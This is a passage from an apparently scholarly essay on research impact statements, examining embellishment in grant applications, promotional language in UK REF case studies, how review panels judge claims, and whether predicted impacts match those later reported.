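Other interviewees complained that nobody could know the answer. One Australian professor compared the question to asking Columbus to announce in advance that he would discover the West Indies. A researcher who thinks the impact is unknowable but writes a confident paragraph about it is not exactly lying, because she does not believe the opposite, but she is not being candid either. Kidd and colleagues count this kind of indifference to truth, along with outright deceit, among the vices that the policy encouraged.

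An Australian arts academic told Chubb that applicants had to describe their own university's research environment and that nobody would mention its faults. Another said that people sought advice on how to disguise their real research agenda as one the funder wanted. Neither practice is limited to impact statements, and Kidd and colleagues note that scientists gave tidied-up accounts of research long before anyone asked them about impact.

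### Whether they had a choice

The UK research councils expected most applicants to describe a pathway to impact, but their guidance allowed those who saw none to use the attachment to explain why. If applicants had trusted this exemption, a theoretical physicist could have simply admitted that she expected no use for her results in her lifetime.

Chubb and Watermeyer report in *Impact sensationalism* that some interviewees said they gave impact little weight when they assessed grants, while others said the opposite. An applicant who does not know which kind of reviewer she will get has good reason to embellish. She risks only a guilty conscience, since a credulous reviewer may reward the embellishment and a sceptical one may ignore it. One UK physical scientist told Chubb that a proposal with scientific fallacies would fail, while one with "impact fallacies" could get through. If he was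 right, applicants were more careful about the science partly because reviewers could check it.

In their public accounts of the study, Chubb and Watermeyer write of "some" and "many" interviewees and give no counts, so it is unclear how many of the 50 saw nothing wrong in this. Their accounts do show that opinion was divided. An Australian lecturer thought that telling a good story about the bigger picture took imagination and involved no lies. Others admitted exaggerating but blamed the funders who had asked the question. The professor who said honest academics would get into trouble with their departments also called the situation "deplorable".

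The lecturer has a point when the text reads as speculation. An applicant who writes "This work might one day help water companies" is being candid if she believes it. But she may lose the grant to rivals who write "will", as the cheap-talk model predicts.

### How far to trust the confessions

Chubb recruited through the two universities' research offices and invited people by email. Almost everyone she contacted took part, and those who declined mostly said they had no time, so refusals did little to skew the sample towards people with a grievance. The research offices may still have suggested people with strong opinions.

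A bigger worry is that the invitation described a study of the challenges of the impact agenda, and Chubb then asked specifically about freedom, value and the duty to be truthful, which would tend to bring out complaints. Many interviewees also disliked the policy. An academic who wants a funder to drop a question has a reason to say that it forces everybody to lie, especially when she is anonymous and risks nothing by confessing. The timing may have encouraged strong language too, since the UK requirement was only a few years old and talk of impact was even newer in Australia. According to the University of York (2016), however, academics in the two countries reacted in much the same way.

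The most serious challenge came from Aidan Byrne, a former chief executive of the Australian Research Council. He said that a small number of proposals went too far, but that most were accurate and expert reviewers had a sharp sense of what was plausible. He had seen far more applications than Chubb had interviewees. But applicants may not believe their own forecasts, even plausible ones, and reviewers cannot tell whether they do. Nor could anyone have known that most of the forecasts were accurate without following the projects for years and comparing the forecasts with the outcomes.

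Times Higher Education's *Academics ‘regularly lie to get research grants’* (2016) reported the study under a stronger headline than the interviews support. Chubb and Watermeyer complained that sensational headlines had elaborated on their findings. The interviews show that senior academics in several fields at two universities were familiar with embellishment, that some of them practised it, and that they expected it to help their applications. They do not show what share of applications were embellished.

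### What the authors of case studies leave out

A matching study would ask researchers, anonymously, whether they believed what they had written in their REF case studies. The closest thing to an admission comes from three researchers writing under their own names. Two of them ran FailSpace, a project from 2020 to 2023 on why arts organisations and their funders find it hard to admit failure. The Arts and Humanities Research Council funded it with almost £350,000. Their universities then invited them to write the project up as a possible case study for REF 2029.

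In *Failures in impact evaluation*, Jancovich, Pitches and Stevenson chose to write about where a project had fallen short of its promises, although they had plenty of successes to report. More than 1,000 professionals had attended workshops, more than 2,000 had downloaded the project's toolkit, and readers had accessed the book 38,000 times by May 2023. But the original grant application had promised more: changes in attitudes, behaviour and policy. The paper argues that the usual format of impact assessment encourages stories of success that mask failures.

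The fault they describe is selective reporting rather than invention. A case study that combined their attendance figures with a letter from one organisation that had changed its practice might contain no false statements, but the panel would never learn what else the applicants had promised. The rules would allow this omission, since REF case studies do not have to report what failed.

Jancovich and colleagues extend the point to harm by discussing "grimpact", a term other scholars coined for the damaging effects of research. One example is the fraudulent 1998 paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism, which changed the behaviour of many parents, and measles returned to England. They also cite the complaint that universities claim full credit for changes that partners outside academia helped to bring about. Omitting these partners exaggerates the university's own contribution.

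This testimony covers a single project and comes from researchers who study failure and are unusually willing to discuss their own. They also published it under their names. Chubb's professors could admit to telling untruths because they were anonymous, but a named academic who confessed to inventing a case study would risk her job and embarrass her university. That a signed article contains no such confession is therefore weak evidence that invention is rare.

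For *Impact Agenda and Practices of Inclusion and Reward for Early Career Researchers*, Djerasimovic and Barke (2026) identified 68 early-career researchers among the people who wrote the 148 highest-rated REF 2021 case studies in the social sciences and humanities, invited the 46 with working email addresses, and interviewed 12. Djerasimovic and Barke wanted to know what these researchers had contributed and how their careers had benefited, not whether they believed the claims in the case studies. They also chose only case studies with top marks, which excluded researchers who had exaggerated a weak case and scored badly.

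Djerasimovic and Barke's results also give some evidence about motive. They conclude that the REF has begun to reward a wider range of skills, including joint research with people outside universities, but that publications and grants still count heavily in academic careers. A junior co-author may therefore gain less from a glowing case study than an applicant gains from a grant that pays for her own project. The university gains more from the case study than the co-author does. In *Hyping the REF*, Hyland and Jiang (2023) cite an estimate that a case with the most significant and far-reaching impact earned about £308,000 in the 2014 exercise.

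Hyland and Jiang (2026), in *Stance in REF submissions*, describe case studies as the joint work of academics and the university's specialist impact officers and communications staff. Candour is harder to define for a group. Suppose the chemist knows that the companies returned her sensor, the impact officer knows only that they tried it, and a communications officer changes "tried" to "adopted" because it reads better. Both officers may believe every word. Only the chemist could spot the error, so the case study's candour depends on how carefully she reads the final draft.

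Case studies must name outside sources, but this deters researchers from inventing claims only if somebody might consult those sources. Times Higher Education's *The impact of impact* quotes one REF 2014 assessor who said that panel members could trace claims back to the research or ask for corroboration, but mostly had no need to.

### Counting promotional words

Text analysis does not rely on researchers admitting to overstating their impact. Hyland and Jiang took 800 case studies from REF 2014, 100 from each of eight subjects, and searched the summary and the account of the impact in each for about 400 promotional words and phrases. They compiled the list from earlier studies of scientific language, a thesaurus and lists of academic vocabulary. It includes what linguists call boosters, which signal certainty (such as "clearly"), and attitude markers, which here express praise (such as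 "important").

The two researchers then read each instance in context. They counted "major" in "a major achievement" but not in a sentence about a major fungus, and they ignored negatives such as "not important". Working separately, they agreed on 97 per cent of their decisions. They found 16,165 promotional expressions in 764,687 words, or 2.11 per 100 words. In an earlier study using the same list, they had found 1.55 per 100 in research articles. A typical case study contained about 20, roughly five more than an article extract of the same length would.

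| Subject | Promotional expressions per 100 words | Promotional expressions per case study |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 2.54 | 22.5 |
| Physics | 2.51 | 25.4 |
| Computer science | 2.23 | 19.3 |
| History | 2.01 | 21.0 |
| English language and literature | 1.99 | 22.8 |
| Allied health professions | 1.99 | 15.6 |
| Education | 1.95 | 18.8 |
| Social work and social policy | 1.71 | 16.2 |

Hyland and Jiang suggest that chemists and physicists promote their work more because it is several steps removed from everyday use and so needs more selling. This agrees with Chubb's finding that the pressure to embellish was greatest in theoretical fields. However, literary scholars told her much the same as physicists did, and the rate of promotional expressions in English cases was below the average of 2.11. The English cases were longer, so a panel member would have read about as many of these expressions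 in an English case as in a chemistry case.

The scientists may also have used more promotional words because they had more new things to describe. "New", "novel" and "leading" were among the most common of these words. A chemist whose sensor uses a new material has to call it new, while a social worker who has improved an existing service has less reason to use the word, and both may be describing their work accurately.

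### Promotion and exaggeration

Hyland and Jiang define hype as language that promotes any aspect of research, on a scale from modest to exaggerated, so their count includes deserved praise. "Significant" was one of the most common words in the collection, but the REF grades cases on their reach and significance, so authors would be expected to use the word. One of their examples, from a social work case, claims that a university's courses improved practice for 6,170 professionals. An assessor could at least ask for attendance records to check that number.

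They also looked at a second set of 800 cases, sorted by the type of impact the university claimed. Cases claiming technological impact had the most promotional language, at 2.53 expressions per 100 words, and those claiming legal impact had the least, at 1.89. As an example of the legal group's restraint, they quote the claim that inheritance law changed "as a direct result of the research" and gave illegitimate children the same fixed rights as legitimate ones.

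The sentence is plainly worded but makes a very large claim. Legislators may have had several reasons to change the law, and the word "direct" implies that none of the others mattered. If the claim is wrong, it is a worse exaggeration than calling a sensor "superb", yet a count of promotional words would barely register it. The count would also miss most omissions and inventions, such as a fabricated sale of 40 sensors reported without adjectives.

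These figures cannot settle whether authors are candid, and counting words such as "important" reveals very little about how many disbelieved their claims. Authors who call their work groundbreaking may believe it, and it is possible to lie without using promotional language. Case studies did promote the work they described more heavily than research articles did, as one would expect when money depends on the text.

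### Between 2014 and 2021

Hyland and Jiang (2025), in *Hype and the manufacture of impact in REF submissions*, extended the work to 6,361 case studies from REF 2021. They again found promotional language throughout, at significantly higher rates than in typical academic writing. Pure-knowledge disciplines used it most, and cases about cultural and technological impact stood out for their claims of novelty and potential. They argue that competition encourages exaggerated accounts of impact and that more measured writing would help keep the assessment objective.

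Hyland and Jiang's comparison with 2014 doesn't show whether authors became bolder once universities had seen which cases did well that year. In the stance study, which covers the same 6,361 cases, they suggest that the style has stabilised. They found about 12.8 markers of the author's attitude or presence per 1,000 words and called this comparable to the 2014 figure for hype. But the 2014 figure was 21.1 per 1,000 words, and it counted a different set of 400 markers. The stance study used about 140, including first-person words such as "our" and cautious expressions such as "possible", which are not hype.

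Removing those two groups leaves boosters and attitude markers, at about 5 per 1,000 words in 2021. This is about a quarter of the 2014 figure, but the difference is much more likely to come from the shorter word list than from authors cutting their promotional language. The two studies also covered different subjects and different parts of the case study, so comparing them doesn't reliably show whether promotional language rose or fell.

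One apparent sign of candour in the stance study is that authors in three of four broad groups of disciplines used cautious expressions more often than boosters. Those in medicine and engineering hedged most. Hyland and Jiang think that these authors hedge because other people can test their claims. But some of their examples don't express doubt about whether the research had an effect. An economics case says what "may" happen to inflation if central banks raise interest rates, and another says it is "possible" to evaluate a country's progress towards development goals. Many of the first-person words come from letters by grateful companies quoted in the case studies, so some of the enthusiasm is not the researchers' own.

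### How the claims of causation are built

The REF's central question is whether the research caused the change, and adjectives have little bearing on it. In *The credibility of research impact statements*, Bonaccorsi, Melluso and colleagues (2021) examined the causal claims directly. They treated case studies as historical explanations, because a claim that research led to a new policy explains a past event. Historians have long argued over when such explanations hold, and the team took conditions for a credible explanation from that literature. They applied these conditions to two groups of REF case studies, one from medicine and engineering and the other from the social sciences and humanities.

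They used semantic hypergraphs, a technique that lets a computer analyse how the parts of a sentence relate to one another. A count of single words would treat "the ministry adopted the method" and "the method surprised the ministry" as nearly the same, although only the first reports an action by the ministry. According to Social Science Space's *Impact looks different across disciplines so lets acknowledge that* (2021), the team found that authors in both groups built their causal claims in the same way and with the same verbs. But authors in the social sciences and humanities used twice as many words for the people, organisations and social groups involved.

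Bonaccorsi and colleagues conclude that credible claims are harder to make in those fields. An invented example shows how having many intermediaries can contribute to this. Suppose a chemist's result reaches households in two steps, through a manufacturer and a water company, and each step has an 80 per cent chance of having depended on the one before. The chance that the whole chain depended on her research is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent. If a historian's work passes through a museum, a teachers' association, an exam board and a ministry, with the same 80 per cent chance at each step, the figure falls to about 41 per cent. If both researchers write that their work "led to" the change, the historian is more likely to be wrong.

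The historian may be just as honest, since naming the museum and the teachers gives a sceptical assessor four places to check her claim. A rival who wrote only that his research changed government policy would mention fewer actors, and might look more credible because he had left out everyone else who deserved credit. The number of actors is therefore a better guide to how hard a claim is to establish than to how honest its author is.

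### Comparing the two kinds of text

Rates of promotional language depend heavily on how people measure them. Comparing counts of promotional words in grant applications with the REF figures would therefore mislead unless the same researchers used the same word list on similar passages. The National Institutes of Health, for example, publishes abstracts of the projects it funds, which could supply the text for the grant side of the comparison.

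The studies that Hyland and Jiang review produced very different results. One team counted 25 positive words in the titles and abstracts of papers in PubMed, the medical research database, and found an almost ninefold increase between 1974 and 2014. Hyland and Jiang's own count in research articles rose by only 19 per cent over 50 years. Two of their own studies, each using about 400 terms, also differed, with 0.36 per 100 words in highly cited papers on COVID-19 and 1.55 in the broader collection of articles. A gap of that size between grant abstracts and case studies could come entirely from the choice of texts.

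Grant abstracts are also hard to compare with case studies, because most of an abstract describes the science, while Hyland and Jiang removed the account of the underlying research from their case studies. Published abstracts come from successful applicants, so they cannot show whether unsuccessful applicants promised more or less. A fair test would have the same readers mark the claims in an application's impact section and in the later case study from the same project.

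Language models complicate any such test. Universities submitted their REF 2021 cases in March 2021, well before the release of ChatGPT, and Chubb's interviews are older still, so this evidence describes what people wrote when they had to choose the words themselves. An applicant can now ask a model for a persuasive paragraph about benefits to water companies without having formed any opinion about them. The paragraph may also contain stronger claims than she would have made unaided. Whether she has been candid then depends on whether she believes the text she submits, even if she wrote little of it.

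A language model can make up a beneficiary as easily as it can embellish the wording. A university reporting past impact might notice the invention when it looks for a source to name, but an applicant who predicts that unnamed companies will benefit has no source to look for.

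## What reviewers and panels can learn from impact claims

An exaggerated impact claim can still be useful to a funder. If every applicant exaggerates a little, but those with better projects can supply more convincing detail, a reviewer may still rank them in roughly the right order. Grant reviewers have to judge applicants from a plan and a prediction. REF panels judge something that has already happened, but they mostly know it through the university's description.

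### What grant reviewers write about

Science Foundation Ireland asked the outside reviewers of its Investigators Programme to comment separately on each application's impact. Ma, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *How to evaluate ex ante impact of funding proposals?*, analysed what the reviewers wrote. They used 261 reports, according to a commentary on the study, Research Impact Canada's *How to evaluate ex ante impact of funding proposals?*

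Reviewers favoured short-term, tangible benefits, especially commercial ones, though the funder had not asked them to. Ma writes in a blog post about the study that the 2016 call defined impact broadly, including health, quality of life, creative output and links with business. Suppose one chemist has a company waiting to license her lead sensor, and another studies how lead dissolves from old pipes, which might change water treatment everywhere in 15 years. Reviewers with this preference would choose the first project even if the second had the larger expected benefit.

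The reviewers may have preferred near-term impact because it was the only kind they felt able to judge. Some told the funder that they could not evaluate long-term impact because it depended on what the research found. They also wrote more concretely about how applicants would pursue impact than about what the impact would be. A reviewer can judge whether two workshops are enough and whether the right engineers will attend, but has little basis for judging a prediction that water will be safer in 2040.

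Many comments in the impact section were about benefits to science, although the funder wanted it to cover economic and societal benefits. Such comments may add little, because the reviewers had already judged the science. If an impact mark largely repeats the science mark, a funder could drop the impact mark and still fund nearly the same projects.

Ma and colleagues advise funders to name the kinds of impact they expect instead of publishing a general wish list, and to give more weight to the process than to the predicted outcome. Ma makes an exception for programmes with specific short-term goals, such as developing a product with an industrial partner, because reviewers can judge feasibility and timing much as they would in a business plan. For exploratory research, she advises reviewers to look at planned activities such as workshops, existing partnerships and university support. These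 are easier to judge than predicted outcomes, but they don't show whether workshops lead to adoption.

Research Impact Canada argues that uncertainty about the future cannot be the whole problem, because the experiments in a proposal have not happened yet either. Reviewers judge the science by looking at the team's record, equipment and methods. Research Impact Canada thinks an impact plan could be judged in the same way, but by people with experience of putting research to use, whom funders are not asking. Australia's medical research funder, NHMRC, has moved some way towards this approach. According to its *RITRA evaluation report*, applicants for two of its grant schemes must report the impact of their past research, and reviewers score it. Reviewers can then assess something that has already happened, but this puts applicants who have not had time to achieve anything at a disadvantage.

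### Whether impact is harder to judge than science

In *Peer review and the ex ante assessment of societal impacts*, Holbrook and Frodeman challenge the belief that scientists can judge scientific merit but not social benefit. They compared peer review at NSF and in the European Commission's research programme around 2011. NSF let reviewers decide how much weight to give Broader Impacts and asked them to comment only on what they felt qualified to judge. The Commission set the weight in advance, listed the impacts it expected from each call, and could reject a proposal that scored below 3 out of 5 for impact.

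The Commission had arrived at this by trial and error. In its programme for 1998 to 2002, three of the five scored criteria concerned societal impact, and reviewers could also comment on several unscored ones. Independent observers found the system too complicated. It required "strategic" experts, who were hard to find, as well as scientific ones. The next programme had a single broad impact criterion, much like NSF's, and the one after that narrowed it to the impacts listed in the call. A Commission official concluded that nobody should try to make EU policy through evaluation criteria.

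NSF's reviewers could give little attention to impact, and many did. The Commission's reviewers had to consider it, but policymakers had already decided which benefits counted, so an applicant with a better idea had nowhere in the application to present it.

Holbrook and Frodeman found no evidence that peer review was worse at judging future societal impact than at judging scientific merit. They asked 490 people, including applicants and reviewers, to rate statements from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). Respondents felt slightly more comfortable assessing the intrinsic value of research than its instrumental value (average scores of 2.12 and 2.78). They gave almost identical answers when asked whether each kind of value was impossible to measure (4.77 and 4.87).

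These answers show how confident reviewers feel, but confident reviewers can be wrong. The study looked at how agencies run their reviews and did not follow projects to their outcomes, so reviewers might be equally good or equally bad at judging science and impact. The comparison does weaken a common excuse for ignoring impact, that scientific judgement is reliable and impact judgement is guesswork.

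### UKRI's verdict

The UK research councils had more than ten years of impact statements to learn from. An internal UKRI memo, reported by Research Professional, said Pathways to Impact had helped to change research culture, but concluded that the information "does not, in the majority of cases, enable us to make better funding decisions". *Coherence Front to Back Key to Usable Impact Statements* (Benneworth and Olmos Peñuela, 2020) includes the quotation in its introduction.

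UKRI was well placed to know, since its councils ran the panels. However, the quoted passage contains no figures, and UKRI was explaining a decision to cut paperwork. "In the majority of cases" is also a weak criticism. Suppose the statements changed only 10 decisions in every 100 grants, each time replacing a project that had a 2 per cent chance of public benefit with one that had a 20 per cent chance. About two more projects per 100 grants would then benefit the public, which could easily justify two pages of text.

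The memo's conclusion fits several explanations of why the statements helped so little, and each would require a different change from the funder. Applicants may all have written much the same thing, as the cheap-talk model predicts, in which case the funder would need to change their incentives. In *The Evaluation Scale* (Derrick and Samuel, 2016), a researcher who had reviewed for a research council describes the impact section as a tick box that everybody ticks. If the statements differed in quality but panels ignored them, the funder would need to change the weight of the criterion. If panels read the statements but gave the best marks to the best science, it would need to change how it chooses reviewers.

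### Judging how far a plan commits the applicant

When UKRI was considering abolishing impact statements, Benneworth and Olmos Peñuela argued that reviewers could still learn something from them if they stopped trying to predict the future. Their argument starts from how reviewers judge the science in a proposal. Each part should use existing knowledge consistently ("activity coherence"), and the parts should fit together ("project coherence"). An applicant who frames the management of a "smart city" as a sociological problem cannot sensibly then propose a purely computational solution, because the first choice limits the later ones.

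They apply the same idea to impact, arguing that research is more likely to be used if it depends on the knowledge of the people who might use it. If a user's question frames the project, or users help to gather the data, the researchers can't easily drop them later. By the time researchers apply for funding, they have usually settled the framing and concepts but can still change the method and analysis. A reviewer should therefore ask how early users get involved and how much of the project depends on them.

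Suppose one team of chemists designs its sensor around a detection limit that a water company's engineers have specified, and will calibrate it on pipes that the company digs up. Another team will develop its sensor alone and hold a workshop in the final month. The first team depends on the company throughout the project, while the second could cancel its workshop without changing anything else.

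The best argument for keeping some kind of impact statement is that a reviewer can check a commitment before the award. But Benneworth and Olmos Peñuela offer a first framework and do not test whether coherent proposals go on to have more impact. A skilled writer can make a weak plan look coherent, and the method is of little use to a theoretical physicist whose users do not exist yet.

### What REF panellists expected to do

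Retrospective claims don't require prediction, but assessors still have to agree on what deserves a high grade. In early 2014, before the first REF panels had assessed any impact, Derrick and Samuel interviewed 62 of the 215 evaluators on the health and life science panels. Twenty-six voiced concerns about the task. Several said they had no idea how to do it and would learn on the job.

They also disagreed about things that would affect the grades. Twenty-nine saw a link between the quality of research and its impact, and some of these thought that only excellent research could have good effects. Another 17 thought the link was weak. Eighteen stressed luck, and 22 thought pursuing impact was outside a researcher's job. Some would count only a measurable result, while others valued the relationships a researcher had built along the way. If a water company adopted the chemists' sensor because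 an engineer happened to sit next to one of them at dinner, and the paper behind it was unremarkable, these evaluators could have given the case very different grades before any discussion.

Panels discussed cases together and settled many such differences, but agreement can also come from a shared bias. Derrick and Samuel (2018) interviewed evaluators before and after the assessment for *Exploring the degree of delegated authority for the peer review*. Beforehand, the evaluators believed strongly that the results had to showcase the value of British research to the public and policymakers so that public funding would continue. Afterwards, they described a group strategy of "generous marking".

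Generous grading does not distort a ranking if it raises every case equally and the scale has room at the top. The REF scale stops at four stars, so if a panel raises every case by one star, those that deserved three become indistinguishable from those that deserved four. In the 2014 results, panels judged 44 per cent of impact outstanding and another 40 per cent very considerable. High grades were to be expected because universities had submitted their best cases, but grades this concentrated do little to distinguish good work from very good work. Panel members whose own disciplines depend on public money also have an interest in judging research to be worth paying for.

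### What panels checked and what they took on trust

For *Towards a cartography of impact*, Watermeyer (2016) interviewed 32 people who had served on REF 2014 panels, mostly in education and sociology, with some chairs and deputy chairs from the arts and humanities. Most said they took the evidence at face value and checked the supporting documents only when they doubted a claim. One recalled that panels were instructed to do this for fairness, because nobody had time to open every link and it would be wrong to open only some. REF 2029 makes this habit a rule by banning panels from following links.

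Panellists often knew what they would have liked to find out. The table lists the difficulties they described to Watermeyer and the more general problem of attribution.

| Claim in the case study | What a panellist could check, given time | What the panellist had to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The research changed a policy | Whether the policy changed and whether the document cites the research | Whether the policy would have changed anyway, and whether it helped anyone |
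| An organisation confirms the benefit in a letter | Who signed it and what it says | Whether the signatory is a friend, and what a letter written on request is worth |
| Many people visited a website | The number of visits | Whether any visitor did anything differently |
| Professionals changed how they work | Statements from some of them | How far the change spread |

Policy changes were the easiest impacts to support because they leave documents, and panellists thought the system favoured them. One panellist who had also helped a university prepare its cases said the university dropped those it could not document, even where the impact may have been greater. Panels therefore saw the best-documented impacts, which were not necessarily the greatest.

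Panellists also disagreed about which effects of research a university had to demonstrate. If a school policy drew on a researcher's findings, some wanted proof that pupils had learned more as a result. Others thought this unreasonable, and one said the question was never fully resolved. A policy that did not help pupils could therefore still count as impact.

Comparisons between subjects were even less reliable. Main panels compared the grades that subject panels awarded and queried unusual results. One interviewee remembered having to consider how it would look in the media if philosophy turned out to be the most impactful discipline in the country. This check can catch a subject panel that grades its own field too generously, but it also pulls the results towards what senior academics already believed, so a surprising but correct finding would have been hard to get accepted.

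REF 2014 happened to allow a comparison between plans and results, because each unit submitted both case studies and a template describing its strategy for supporting impact. One panellist told Watermeyer that some departments with poor strategies had excellent case studies, and some with impressive strategies had weak ones. Another thought the templates depended heavily on skill with words and were very hard to check, whereas a suspicious reader could at least look up the evidence for a case study. Several case studies described pure luck, such as an unexpected phone call from someone who wanted to use the research. These are recollections, and Watermeyer notes that his interviewees tended to justify their own work, but almost all of them wanted to fold the template into another part of the submission.

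Panels also spent little time on impact. One member had about 300 publications to assess but only about 10 case studies to examine in detail, and the case studies took roughly a day. Since each university submitted few cases per subject, one misjudged case could change its impact score substantially.

### A rehearsal at Cardiff

Outsiders cannot watch REF panels, but Watermeyer and Hedgecoe observed a rehearsal, which they describe in *Selling 'impact'* (2016). About 18 months before the 2014 submission deadline, senior academics and a few people from outside academia spent two days grading Cardiff University's draft case studies at the university's request. Many of the academics later served on real REF panels.

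The reviewers talked more about presentation than anything else. One agreed that a case had a strong story but gave it a single star because the writing was pedestrian and undersold the research. Another gave two stars to a case that he thought would be unclassified on presentation alone. Reviewers had little evidence about the underlying research, so they relied on the prestige of the journals that had published it. They worried that benefits confined to Wales would seem parochial, and they distrusted cases built on public engagement.

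A rehearsal makes style look more important than it is, because its purpose is to improve the drafts and the reviewers were guessing what other people would like. Some of their guesses were wrong. A real panel later gave a high score to a case about the physicist Brian Cox's television work, the sort of case that Cardiff's reviewers considered risky. However, Watermeyer found that real panellists also struggled to separate the impact from the way researchers sold it. When readers can't check most of the evidence, a clear account of a modest benefit has a good chance of scoring higher than a muddled account of a large one, so a university can raise its grade by hiring a better writer.

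People from outside academia might have corrected for this, since they know what research users value. At Cardiff, academics outnumbered them by about 12 to 1 on most panels. When one outsider praised a case for its influence on civic society and asked about media coverage, the chair replied that engagement did not count as impact. In the real exercise, outside assessors told Watermeyer that they had expected researchers to explain how their work would come to be used, but that researchers rarely did.

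### Knowing how the story ended

Two well-known experiments on hindsight bias suggest another worry about judging research afterwards. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them how it had ended, with different groups hearing different endings. People who had heard an ending thought it had been more likely all along than people who had heard none did. In a further experiment, the effect persisted even when he asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome.

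Outcome bias is the tendency to judge the quality of a decision by its outcome. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked students to rate the thinking behind decisions described to them. In one case, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that carried a known risk of death. Students rated the doctor's thinking more highly when the patient survived than when he died, although they had all the information the doctor had. The students whom the researchers asked said that outcomes should not affect such ratings.

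REF panels are less exposed to outcome bias than one might expect, because they grade the outcome itself. One panellist told Watermeyer that the rules required the impact and not the planning. The bias becomes a danger when a university or funder treats a four-star case as proof that the researcher chose her project wisely. A funder can still learn something about her judgement from her success, because it knows much less than she did when she began. Baron and Hershey's students, by contrast, already knew everything the doctor knew, so the patient's death could teach them nothing about his reasoning.

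Hindsight bias is more serious for the REF, because attribution depends on what would have happened without the research. A panellist who knows that the water company replaced its pipes may feel that the sensor was bound to lead to this and give it too much credit, or feel that the company was bound to replace them anyway and give it too little. The university writes the case study to encourage the first reaction. A dated record would help to correct both. For example, a note in the original grant application that no water company planned to replace its pipes would give the panel some idea of how things looked before anyone knew the outcome.

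### What a language model can score

If the grade depends mainly on the text, a language model given only the text should be able to predict it. Kayvan Kousha and Mike Thelwall tested this in *Assessing the societal influence of academic research with ChatGPT* (2024). They gave a small OpenAI model the official grading guidelines and more than 6,000 case studies from REF 2021. Because the REF does not publish grades for individual cases, they compared the model's scores with each department's average impact score.

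The model's scores correlated positively with the panels' scores in every subject, from 0.18 in economics to 0.56 in psychology. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in the panels' scores that the model accounted for, about 3 per cent in economics and 31 per cent in psychology. The correlations would probably have been higher with the grades of individual cases, and later models may do better.

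The model agreed best with the panels when it saw only the title and summary, and adding the full account of the impact made the match worse. Perhaps a good summary contains what an assessor needs and the rest is a distraction. Panels may also respond largely to the size of the headline claim. The model did not check whether the claimed impact had happened in either case. A model that matched the panels perfectly would reproduce their trust in the university's account, and universities could use the same model to revise their drafts until the score went up.

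### What each design costs

RAND Europe, a research institute that evaluated the impact part of REF 2014 for the funding bodies, estimated that universities spent about £55 million preparing their impact submissions. They submitted roughly 7,000 case studies, so the cost was a little under £8,000 per case study, including the strategy templates. The funding bodies used the REF results to allocate about £1.6 billion a year, a fifth of it for impact. Over six years, preparation cost about 3 per cent of the impact funding.

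Cardiff's two-day rehearsal illustrates where the money went. According to Watermeyer and Hedgecoe, the university committed about 100 of its most senior academic and administrative staff, which amounts to some 200 working days before anybody had revised a draft. Other universities hired professional writers. If a top case earns about £308,000, the estimate that Hyland and Jiang cite, another round of editing that raises the chance of a top grade by 5 percentage points is worth about £15,400 to the university. Universities as a whole gain nothing from this editing, because total funding is fixed and the money comes from rivals.

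An impact statement in a grant application costs far less than a REF case study, but rejected applicants have to write one too. Around 2011, NSF was receiving more than 40,000 proposals a year. If each applicant spent one day on Broader Impacts, that would take 40,000 working days, or about 180 people working full time. At £400 a day, it would cost £16 million a year, and over six years it would exceed what British universities spent on impact in REF 2014. The UK councils handled fewer applications, so Pathways to Impact probably cost less. But if one application in four succeeded, applicants wrote four statements for every grant awarded, and by UKRI's own account most of those statements did not improve the decision.

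## Whether predicted impacts match the impacts later reported

UKRI concluded that impact statements rarely helped its panels choose between applications, but the statements' predictions could still have come true. Finding out how many did requires comparing old applications with a record of what happened later. REF case studies make this possible for some projects because many name the grants that funded the research.

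### 209 forecasts and the claims that followed

Yaqub, Malkov and Siepel (2023), in *How unpredictable is research impact?*, traced REF case studies to the funding applications behind them, which gave 2,194 pairs of a case study and a grant. For all the pairs, they compared the topic of the impact with the remit of the funder. This test is easy to pass, because a medical funder mostly pays for medical research, which mostly affects health. For 209 pairs, they also compared the impact described at the funding stage with the impact the university later claimed. The two aligned in 76 per cent of these pairs, or about 159.

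The comparison covered the topic of the impact and its stakeholders, meaning the people or organisations involved. According to Research Impact Canada's *How unpredictable is research impact?*, a summary of the paper, the topics aligned at least to some extent in 84 per cent of the pairs and the stakeholders in 88 per cent. If a pair had to align on both to count, the overall figure would lie between 72 and 84 per cent, so 76 per cent is consistent with such a rule. The paper counts a topic match as exact when the application predicts a particular technology or output and the same one appears in the case study. The chemists' lead sensor would be an exact match if their application had named it, and perhaps a partial one if they had only promised better ways to find contaminants.

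Neither measure accounts for the size of the effect. If the chemists had predicted that their sensor would find most of the lead pipes in England, and the case study reported that one company had tested 40 pipes with it, the topic and the stakeholder would both match. The comparison also relies on the university's account of what happened, including its claim that the research was responsible. Some pairs would also match by chance. An application about lead sensors and a case study about water filters would both concern drinking water and mention water companies, even if the two projects were unrelated.

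Even so, the result counts against some researchers' claim in interviews that nobody could foresee impact. When a project led to an impact that a university could report, the applicant had usually predicted roughly what it would concern and who would be involved.

In a second post under the same title, Research Impact Canada says that applications and case studies were consistent in 61 per cent of the pairs funded by the Arts and Humanities Research Council. The figure was 39 per cent in science and technology facilities, 36 per cent for the Economic and Social Research Council and 27 per cent in the life sciences. All four are well below the overall 76 per cent, so they probably count only close matches, although the post treats them as comparable with it. They are more useful for comparing fields with one another.

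The arts and humanities probably lead partly because their applicants often promise something they can make themselves. Fast Track Impact's *10 lessons from grant proposals* (2016) describes the plan behind the Old Bailey Online, a free, searchable edition of the proceedings of London's main criminal court from 1670 to 1834. The plan identified three groups of users, and the team had already surveyed their needs. Once the edition was online, much of the prediction had come true. By contrast, a biologist who predicts a new treatment also needs a company to develop it, a regulator to approve it and doctors to prescribe it.

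### Research done with its users

Just over half of the 209 pairs involved co-production, in which researchers carry out the work with its intended users. Yaqub and colleagues (2022) reported in their earlier preprint that predicted and claimed impacts aligned especially often in these projects. This finding supports Benneworth and Olmos Peñuela's advice, which they had not tested against outcomes, that reviewers should consider how far a project depends on its users.

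The link has several possible explanations. Working with a water company may keep the chemists on a problem the company has, which makes their forecast more likely to come true. The company may also have joined because it already intended to buy a sensor, in which case the forecast was already likely to come true. Or co-production may make the impact easier to report, since a partner who has worked with the chemists for five years will readily sign a letter for the REF. This last effect would raise the number of matching case studies even if co-produced projects succeeded no more often than others.

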